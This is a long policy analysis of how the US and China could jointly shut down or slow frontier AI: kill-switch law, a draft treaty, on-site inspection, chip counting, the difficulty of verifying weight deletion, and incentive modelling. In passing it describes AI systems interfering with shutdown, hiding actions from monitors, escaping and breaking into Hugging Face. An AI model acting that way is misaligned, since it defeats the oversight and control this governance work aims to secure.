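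Conner and MacCarthy both call the result de facto licensing, because a developer that declines to cooperate knows what happened to Anthropic. That gives officials a lot of influence over releases, but it is much less clear that it would get every company to withdraw models its income depends on, especially if one chose to fight in court.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government explicit power to order AI systems shut down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Covered incidents include a system interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The department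 could then order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and officials would check through audits, operating data or on-site inspections. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

Even if Congress passed the bill, it would be a poor tool for a joint shutdown. The department could act only after an incident, and only against the company concerned. A treaty with China would not count as an incident, and neither would a well-founded fear that an incident was coming. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and companies that do not offer their systems to others. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes, the Hugging Face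 break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered that break-in, which had made headlines two days before the bill was introduced.

The bill's size thresholds could leave further gaps. It covers a system only if training used more than $100 million of computing and the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue threshold could exclude a powerful new model in its first months on sale, although the department could revise the definitions. The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their leadership, wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

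Some developers say they want a law of this kind. Rozenshtein cites an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that independent assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Congress would also have to settle who could order a shutdown. Kevin Frazier and Lisa Klaassen argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left this dangerously unclear, along with what the order would turn off and when it would be justified.

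### Chinese and European powers

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, already let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. Regulators can also arrange technical blocks on foreign services that break Chinese rules. But the Measures are mostly about content, and they exclude organisations that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Regulators can therefore use them to close a chatbot, but not to stop the developer's internal research.

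Beijing can do far more than those rules suggest. The Cairo Review lists the state's tools as cybersecurity reviews, model registration, Communist Party channels inside companies, government contracts, control over who gets computing power, and administrative guidance. The Review predicts that Beijing would respond to a crisis with tighter licensing and direct instructions long before it seized a company. MacCarthy adds that regulators already review AI services before launch to control their output, and could easily adapt that system to safety.

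The Cairo Review also identifies a weakness in this system: heavy control may drive away the engineers and slow the experiments that make Chinese companies competitive. That matters much less for a shutdown, which only requires companies to stop. A more practical limit is that some Chinese developers may run models on computers abroad, where Beijing can instruct the company but cannot reach the machines. The American government has shown that it can get a frontier model taken down within hours, whereas Beijing's speed is inferred from its general power over companies.

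The European Union could close off one large market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American or Chinese developer could comply by blocking European customers and keep running the model everywhere else. The Act also exempts military uses and models made solely for scientific research. The Act would help a joint shutdown mainly by covering other developers, such as France's Mistral, and by stopping companies from moving their customers' business to Europe.

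### What an abrupt stop would cost

The law firm HSF Kramer warns that American frontier models may be critical to the operations of many international companies, which could lose access to them without notice. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, another law firm, concluded from the events of June that no organisation should build its work around a single model. That is sensible advice for when one supplier fails, but having a second supplier would not help if both stopped on the same day.

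A shutdown would disrupt businesses that use open-weight models less. MacCarthy reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for one customer-service application, and that the delivery company DoorDash and the legal-technology firm Harvey also use Chinese models. They could keep using these models if they run the weights themselves or pay an independent host to do it. Customers who had paid for the strongest closed services would lose the most. Companies that expect a shutdown would therefore have a reason to switch to open-weight models beforehand, and the more that switched, the less a shutdown would achieve.

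Large computer outages suggest that recovery can take much longer than the original fault. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but airlines cancelled flights for days and hospitals postponed treatment, partly because staff had to repair many machines by hand. The comparison is loose, because an AI shutdown would leave the computers working. But the outage shows that the damage depends on what people have connected to a service, which they may discover only when it stops.

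Advance notice would reduce the damage by giving users time to prepare manual procedures or move to a simpler model. Governments could give a few weeks' warning with little downside if they want to buy time for safety research, but not if a model is out of control and they have to act immediately.

The AI Kill Switch Act also tries to limit the disruption by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and to consider having companies move essential operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. This could remove the need to exempt hospitals. Many of their uses of AI, such as summarising records, probably don't need the newest frontier model and could switch to an older one below the shutdown threshold.

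Cyber defence is harder, because defenders may need models as strong as the attackers'. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight the July break-in. The company's co-founder Thomas Wolf said that defenders need nearly the best tools "within hours or even minutes". The problem is real, although Wolf has an interest in raising it because his company promotes open models. If criminals kept their open-weight copies during a shutdown, turning off the closed models could hurt defenders more than attackers.

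An exemption for cyber defence would keep in operation the same models whose hacking skills worried officials in June. The exempt group could also be large, as the list of trusted partners for Mythos 5 was. If the shutdown is meant to stop an out-of-control model, any exemption for that model defeats the purpose. Exempting a small group of well-vetted users adds comparatively little risk if the aim is to prevent misuse. A shutdown meant to gain time could also allow defensive use, as long as nobody used the models to develop better AI. That condition would be hard to enforce, because a model that finds and fixes software faults can also write code for AI research.

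Exemptions would also make the shutdown easier to reverse. An exempt model stays loaded on accelerators, with staff maintaining it, so its developer could reopen it to other users within minutes. A rival government that saw a busy data centre would also have trouble telling whether it was being used to protect hospitals or to train the next model.

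## Plans for a two-country halt and ways to check compliance

Two rival governments that agreed to stop would each want proof that the other had stopped. Researchers have designed treaties and inspection schemes to provide that proof, mostly for a halt to developing stronger models. A shutdown of existing models could use the same inspectors and much of the same equipment, but the inspectors would have to check different things.

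### The draft treaty

The most complete design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published with a commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its fifteen articles are meant to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. That may take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

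Articles I to III set out the aim, definitions and governance. Every member promises not to develop superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, makes decisions when both agree. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections and adjusts the technical limits, and either country can veto its decisions.

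Article IV limits how much arithmetic a training run can use, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and the developer must first report its code and data. Smaller runs need no permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight designs, lists three others that name a limit, with limits 10 to 1,000 times higher.

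Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. A limit on computation weakens over time, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. Articles VIII and IX therefore restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

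Articles V to VII deal with hardware. Within 120 days, each country would register all but its smallest clusters of accelerators and bring them into declared facilities. It would also admit monitors to its chip factories. Inspectors would watch these facilities continuously, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and would rerun some computing jobs to check that the owner had described them honestly. If inspectors still could not tell whether a facility was complying, its owner would have to switch the machines off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

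Article X of the MIRI draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The host country must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. But the Council decides by consensus, so either China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused country has no right to refuse, although Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that no member has ever used the convention's challenge inspections. If a country blocked an inspection under the MIRI draft, the other country would have to rely on its own spies and satellites and on whistleblowers, whom members would have to offer asylum.

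Enforcement starts with a formal complaint under Article XI. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII lets a member disable another country's AI hardware by cyberattack or military force, and commits the other members not to treat this as a provocation. The precedents in the commentary include strikes on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so a threat of force between the two would be much harder to believe.

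The last three articles cover tests of permitted models, amendments and withdrawal. A country can leave on 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over its large clusters or permanently disable them.

### What the treaty leaves running

The MIRI draft proposes a halt, so companies could keep selling the models they already have. A declared data centre could keep serving an existing version of ChatGPT if inspectors were satisfied that it wasn't training anything new. According to the draft, nobody can stop people from using open-weight models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the proposed training limit, and developers had published the weights of many of them. To stop people from making those models much stronger, the draft would ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.

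This tolerance rests on a judgement from August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously seem enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that if models capable of this appear before a treaty does, governments will have to control inference as well as training. Such models may now exist. By June 2026, Scher expected that AI would be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. A treaty signed under those conditions would have to restrict what existing models do, which would bring it closer to a shutdown.

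The draft also comes in a staged version, which Scher and colleagues describe as one possible path and not a recommendation. The United States and China begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential lists of data centres and high-risk systems each year, and warn each other before major training runs. In the third stage, they negotiate limits and test inspection methods. The treaty takes effect only in the fourth stage. The last two stages cover solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

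The first three stages would not stop any model, but they would make a later shutdown much faster, because each government would already know roughly what the other had and whom to call.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

In August 2026, Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed a simpler scheme called "whole-lab inspection", in which American inspectors would work inside Chinese laboratories and Chinese inspectors would work inside American ones. They argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments do not need to wait for tamper-proof chips or other new technology.

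The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres and question staff. They would also get read-only access to the company's messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. Much of this material already exists. Choussat and Khoja report that most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, and that companies constantly save logs of their experiments. Inspectors could use AI agents to search the records for possible violations and then investigate these themselves.

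With that much access, inspectors could enforce detailed rules. They could check whether any of the jobs using the most computing power were AI research, limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or allow further training for medicine but not for coding. They could also test whether a company's kill switches work.

Using people where the technology is not ready is an older idea. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Permanent inspectors would partly fix the lack of continuous monitoring. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors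 at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, but they work for the plant's own government, while whole-lab inspection would bring in inspectors from a rival government.

### How well the answers to objections hold up

One objection to inspections is that inspectors would steal trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that a determined state can steal them anyway, by bribing staff or hacking the company, and that staff who change jobs already carry ideas between laboratories. Scher agrees that corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. But an inspector would have legal, daily access to nearly everything, whereas a thief gets only some of the information, often late and at some risk. American developers would also reveal more than they learned, because they are ahead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own treaty.

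A full shutdown would greatly reduce this problem. Inspectors enforcing a slowdown must understand what the machines are computing, but in a shutdown they mostly need to know whether the machines are running, which they can check with a power meter. A cluster of 10,000 H100 accelerators draws about 10 megawatts when busy. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power to a whole facility as the reliable fallback when other checks are inconclusive.

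Hidden sites are a more serious objection. Choussat and Khoja propose finding them by counting chips. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so auditors could total the chips in the manufacturers' production and sales records, subtract those in declared data centres, and look for the rest with satellite images and electricity data.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures in which researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million untraced. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of those. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and a manufacturer's records would not show where those went.

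Satellites can help find large data centres. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government actively trying to hide a site could conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

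Counting chips would therefore make a very large secret training project risky, which is most of what a slowdown needs. It works less well for a shutdown, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A government could keep running a frontier model in a building that no one would pick out in satellite images.

The third objection is that a state could deliberately deceive the inspectors. Choussat and Khoja answer that people on site are harder to fool than monitoring devices, which a state could defeat by extracting a chip's secret keys or faking its workload. That is plausible if a company is acting alone, but a government that is taking part in the deception may have ordered the people who write the logs to leave out the real work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes continuous monitoring to detect active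 deception, and reports that the framework's designers consider that level not yet feasible.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* objected that governments would keep inspectors out of classified sites and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. The reply was that chip counts would expose such sites, and that the other country could then impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies or sabotage the project, as states have done with secret nuclear programmes. This may deter cheating, but it doesn't verify compliance. A government that sabotaged a site without knowing what was inside could destroy a deal that its rival was keeping.

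Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Soviet inspectors counted each other's warheads. According to the commentary on the MIRI draft, inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could weigh vehicles leaving former missile factories and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter the sites. These checks were enough because a missile is too big to leave unnoticed, whereas a model can leave a laboratory on a portable drive or over the internet.

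### What inspectors can check

Inspectors would have a much easier time with some activities than with others.

| Activity | What inspectors can examine | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Power use, network traffic, records of computing jobs | A run split between many small sites |
| Research | Code, logs and staff | Experiments on a handful of accelerators |
| Inference | Activity at declared data centres | Copies running on hardware they don't know about |
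| Deletion of weights | The copies the developer shows them | Every other copy |

Training is the easiest activity to detect because it needs so much hardware and the accelerators must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Inspectors could replace the fast cables between groups of chips with slow ones. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. This setup is enough for answering questions in text but not for taking part in efficient large-scale training.

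Another method is compute accounting, one of the checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). A data centre records everything its chips do, inspectors repeat a sample of the work, and the owner must then show that too few chip-hours are left over for a banned run. The repeat runs need a computer that both governments trust, which is hard to arrange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid a similar difficulty by monitoring a whole data centre's connection to the outside world.

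Research leaves fewer physical traces. Scher cites a study that found developers had worked out around half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could find every cluster that small. But only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so inspectors could watch those people and the large experiments. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective of the 28 methods in his catalogue against secret projects. He suggests copying an American financial regulator that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

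Watching people works less well once AI can do the research, because a secret project then needs only chips and a capable model. Inspectors would have to check largely for inference instead. Scher concludes that monitoring inference would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. Scher and Thiergart largely agree, and suggest keeping a model's weights inside one well-guarded data centre so that inspectors have only one place to watch. A developer would have to do this before the weights spread, so it is already too late for models on partner clouds, such as Claude, and for any open-weight model.

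### Why nobody can prove deletion

A promise to delete the weights is the hardest to check, though it looks like the strongest a government could make. Inspectors could load a file, run it to confirm it was the real model, and watch a technician destroy the drive, but they would not know whether another copy remained in a backup, on a partner's servers or in a safe.

The files are also easy to hide. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Almost every method for finding a secret data centre depends on detecting its power use, heat or staff, and a stored drive has none of these.

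Arms inspectors can verify destruction because they deal with physical objects. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks declared nuclear material from one facility to the next, so missing material shows up as a discrepancy in the records. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. Under the MIRI draft, officials would similarly supervise the destruction of AI chips and issue a certificate. Inspectors can't account for model weights as they do for nuclear material, because copying weights uses up nothing and leaves the original unchanged.

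Developers face a related problem when they try to remove particular data from a trained model. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that can reconstruct a model as though it had never been trained on the data, with records that an auditor can check. But deleting the data from one store does not show that it is gone from backups, caches, saved versions of the model or other copies. Checking a halt could be harder, because the data's owner wants the data gone, while a government might secretly want to keep a copy of its best model.

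A whistleblower with a hidden copy could prove within minutes that a government had lied, but no search could prove that no copies remained. Rewards for informants and severe penalties for cheating would make it riskier to hide a copy, particularly if many engineers knew about it. They would be less effective against a copy made by two or three officials.

Keeping the weights avoids the need for this proof, but it lets a developer restart the model within hours. The treaty would have to slow a restart by controlling the hardware, and today's methods mostly detect restarts rather than prevent them. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities. Inspectors could put similar seals on a data centre's power supply. If someone switched the power back on, the broken seal would alert inspectors within minutes or days, depending on its design.

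Scher and colleagues mention stronger options for countries worried about a sudden withdrawal. Each government could install kill switches in the other's data centres, new chips could require regular permission from several countries to keep working, or members could move important hardware to third countries. The electronic versions are not ready, and the commentary estimates that chip controls able to withstand a capable state need two to five more years of work. None of these options would affect a hidden copy running on hidden chips.

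### A simultaneous shutdown, step by step

Neither MIRI's treaty nor whole-lab inspection includes a timetable for switching off models already in use. The timetable below combines parts of both proposals. It assumes that the governments keep the weights and that they want to prevent misuse or gain time, so they can do some preparation first.

| Step | What happens | How a side could gain by delay |
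|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Each government lists its frontier models, the known copies of their weights and the data centres that run them | By finishing a training run, or moving copies and chips out of sight |
| Inspectors in place | Teams enter sites in both countries at the same hour | By arguing about visas, names and secret sites while staff clean up the records |
| Switch-off | Training stops, then internal use, then public service | By being the last to stop, and so gaining customers and research time |
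| Monitoring | Inspectors watch meters, seals and cameras, and visit suspicious sites | By using up every deadline in a dispute |
| Restart | Both sides remove the seals at an agreed hour | By withholding consent while catching up, or by preparing early |

The declaration should come with an immediate freeze on training, even before compliance can be properly checked. MIRI's draft allows 120 days to register chips. By the assumptions in its commentary, a data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so in 120 days it could do about a thousand times as much training as the treaty would permit in a single run. American developers would gain more from training during those months because they have more hardware. A delay in closing public services would help Chinese developers more, since they could keep learning from the answers of stronger American models.

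Inspectors could start with the largest sites, which do most of the training and serve most of the customers, before the register of clusters is complete. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters of 10,000 H100s or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by the tenth day and those of 100 by the hundredth. The draft suggests that teams should be able to reach any declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. Governments could agree on inspectors' names months in advance, which would remove one excuse for delay.

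The two sides could take turns switching off chips in small rounds, so that cheating in any one round would gain little. They would first have to agree on what counts as an equal step, because the United States has added roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China since 2022. If each side switched off the same number of chips per round, China would have none left when the United States had turned off about a seventh of its own. Equal percentages make more sense because both sides would reach zero together, although the United States would give up about seven times as many chips each round. Public services would still need a single deadline.

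Once the machines are off, the main danger is a slow response to cheating. Under the MIRI draft, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council then orders an inspection, the country has another 24 hours to open the site. A government that used all of its time could keep inspectors out for about six days, even if the Council decided instantly and nobody used a veto. In that time, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete five training runs at the treaty's limit, or someone could carry the weights somewhere else. The draft lets officials watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it only during the final 24 hours. A shutdown treaty would need to start this monitoring as soon as a country complained.

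The restart would repeat the problems of the switch-off in reverse. The first company back would pick up the others' customers, so the agreement should set a single restart time for all companies, as it does for the switch-off. If restarting requires both governments to consent, the country that is behind in AI could keep refusing while it builds chip factories or trains engineers. If either government can restart alone, each will have to keep its machines nearly ready to run in case the other restarts.

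The order changes if a model is out of control. Both governments would want every known copy shut down within minutes and would send inspectors afterwards. Neither would gain much from delay unless it believed the model threatened only the other country.

### How the deal would end

A shutdown needs an agreed way to end, or it will end when one side loses patience. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None stated what would have to happen for its purpose to be achieved. Their rules on ending mainly cover a member that wants to leave early. The United States used such a rule to leave the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

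Finke separates conditions for relaxing the limits from conditions for ending the agreement altogether, and judges both by how accurately they track the danger, how easily members can check them, how much freedom they leave governments and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. No option does well on everything:

- A fixed end date is easy to check and has plenty of precedent. But it says nothing about whether AI has become safer, and developers who expect the agreement to lapse will spend the last months getting ready to race.
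- A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not accept its verdict.
- A long period without AI accidents would be some evidence of safety. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose, though, and a quiet period under restrictions reveals little about what would happen without them.
- A single international AI project could replace the national ones and set its own pace. It would require more cooperation than states have perhaps ever managed.

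Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement would run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the deal by two years or end it. A country could withdraw on four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as an outsider catching up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond.

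MIRI's draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice. Its commentary suggests lifting the restrictions once safety researchers have a years-long record of success and broadly agree that their methods work. That condition fits the danger better than a fixed date, but governments could argue for a long time about whether it had been met. Under Finke's plan they would at least have to decide, but the deal could lapse while AI is still unsafe.

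Both designs assume that existing models keep running, so customers have less reason to demand an early end to the halt. A five-year shutdown of every frontier model would be far more expensive. Notice periods would also protect the other side less under a shutdown, because a company that had kept its weights could break the rules and restart in an afternoon. Four months' notice would protect the other side only if the seals or locks on the hardware stayed in place for the full four months.

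How the shutdown should end also depends on why the governments acted. If they wanted to prevent a particular kind of misuse, they could restart each model once testers were satisfied with its new safeguards. If they were responding to an escaped model, they could never be certain that every copy was gone, so they would have to decide how long to go without any sign of it before restarting. A shutdown meant to gain time for safety research has the least obvious end point, because the two governments would have to agree on when the research had succeeded.

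## Whether Washington and Beijing would agree and keep to it

Inspectors can make cheating riskier, but neither government will sign a deal or stay in one unless it expects to do better by stopping than by carrying on. A simple model from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when that would be true.

### The incentive to keep a deal

Suppose each government can either switch off its dangerous models or secretly keep running them. Five quantities decide which is better:

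- H is the harm each side would avoid if every dangerous model in the world stopped.
- r is the share of H that models outside the deal would still cause.
- s is the share of the remaining, avoidable harm that would disappear if only one side stopped.
- C is what switching off costs a side in lost business, research and military use.
- A is the advantage a side gains by cheating while its rival complies.

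If both sides keep the deal, each avoids (1 − r)H of harm and pays C. A cheat still avoids s(1 − r)H, because the rival's models are off, and it also saves C and gains A. Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating when

(1 − s)(1 − r)H ≥ C + A

The numbers below are only illustrative. They assume that H is 100, s is 0.5, C is 20 and A is 10, and that a side that stops alone also loses 10 because its rival pulls ahead.

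| What happens | Gain to this side if r = 0.2 | Gain to this side if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 60 | 30 |
| This side cheats, the rival complies | 50 | 35 |
| This side complies, the rival cheats | 10 | −5 |
| Neither side stops | 0 | 0 |

With r at 0.2, the left side of the inequality is 40 and the right side is 30, so the deal holds. With r at 0.5, the left side falls to 25 and each side gains more by cheating, even though each would gain 30 from a deal that held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by running its models whatever the other does, but when both do so they end up with nothing. The tipping point is an r of 0.4. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded count towards r, as do models from other countries. The more harm these models can do, the less reason either government has to keep a promise about its closed models.

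The value of s depends on the danger. If each side's models account for about half of the misuse, s is about 0.5. If a single out-of-control model could cause the whole catastrophe, one side achieves little by stopping alone, and s might be 0.1. With s at 0.1 and r at 0.2, a side would gain 60 by keeping the deal and only 18 by cheating, but it would lose 22 if it stopped and its rival didn't. Neither side would want to cheat a partner it trusted, but each would stop only if it saw at least a one-in-three chance that the other would comply. Inspections would help mainly by reassuring each side that the other was complying.

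In the model, each side decides only once whether to keep the deal, although a real deal could last for years. Suppose the table's figures are for one year, and a side that cheats when r is 0.5 loses the deal from the second year on. It gains 35 once, while a side that keeps the deal gains 30 every year. Over two years, a side gains more by keeping the deal, provided that inspectors would notice cheating and that a year of secret cheating wouldn't give the cheater a permanent lead.

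Nobody knows the values, and the two governments may not agree on H. Their 2026 statements give some idea of how each sees the bargain.

### The calls for a slowdown

AI companies and their staff made the year's most prominent proposals. Almost all are for pacing, which would limit how quickly models improve without halting development or shutting models down.

On 4 June, Anthropic published a report called *When AI Builds Itself*. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the report warned that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years (recursive self-improvement) and called on the leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. The call was conditional, since a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries" to agree, according to the report as quoted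 in Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Employees of AI laboratories issued their own statement in July.

The subject reached a much larger public in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. In a post, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post had 170 million views when Smith (2026) reproduced it a few days later in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

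On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the most detailed proposal from inside the industry. It argues for slowing down because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

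Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argues that an extra year or two now would be far more useful if researchers spent it on making models safe. He says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits. The last step would be to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's.

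For that last step, Amodei describes a ladder of possible agreements. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list them from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Governments ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons.
2. They agree to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. They set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
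4. They accept "full pacing, or even 'pause'", which would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each country its deterrent. He writes that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. In the model's terms, he is proposing a deal with a small C. The ladder's top step is at most a halt, and no step would switch off a model already in use.

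The essay also limits how far the United States should slow down alone. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the argument that companies in democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. If Raschka's gap between the best closed and open-weight models is a fair estimate of that lead, the democracies could gain about three months alone, and the rest of Amodei's year or two would depend on Beijing.

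### Altman, Musk and Trump

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the plan and also made clear that it was not a halt. He wrote that AI progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and promised to bring in outside evaluators too. He also told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026).

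That support fell well short of an agreement. All three companies compete for the same customers, and Musk's three words did not commit SpaceXAI to anything. Huamani and Chan also report objections from smaller developers. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a few powerful laboratories in one country should not write the rules behind an exemption from antitrust law.

President Trump rejected the idea. In a post on 14 September, he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage, and told the audience over the speaker that Amodei's essay "won't stop our progress".

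His administration has been more flexible than those remarks suggest. Within two weeks it had agreed to regular talks with China about AI risks. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the White House has also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. Neither the talks nor the accord limits how fast an American company can develop AI.

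### Beijing's objections

Global Times published its rebuttal on 18 September, much of it about motive. Amodei's essay appeared a day after news broke that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and the company had recently committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra the same month. Chinese analysts told the newspaper that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules, since large developers can afford safety tests and audits that would slow smaller ones. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made much the same accusation.

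The share sale doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because a company can profit from a warning that is true. The sale is a better reason to doubt voluntary promises, since a company with investors to satisfy has a high C. It also suggests judging the companies by what they give up.

The newspaper's stronger objection is to the terms. Amodei wants China to accept limits on its pace while the United States keeps its chip export controls and does more to stop distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China would have to slow down while behind and would also lose two ways of catching up. A professor at the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that the essay was "an attempt to hang on to a vanishing market lead". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power,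 and that he needs nobody's permission to speed up or slow down.

Forlini writes that both presidents had rejected a slowdown, but the evidence is much clearer for Trump. On the Chinese side, she quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who condemned "fear-mongering". According to Global Times, Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Guo's reply therefore rejects the idea that China is the danger, but leaves open whether Beijing would discuss limits that applied equally to both countries.

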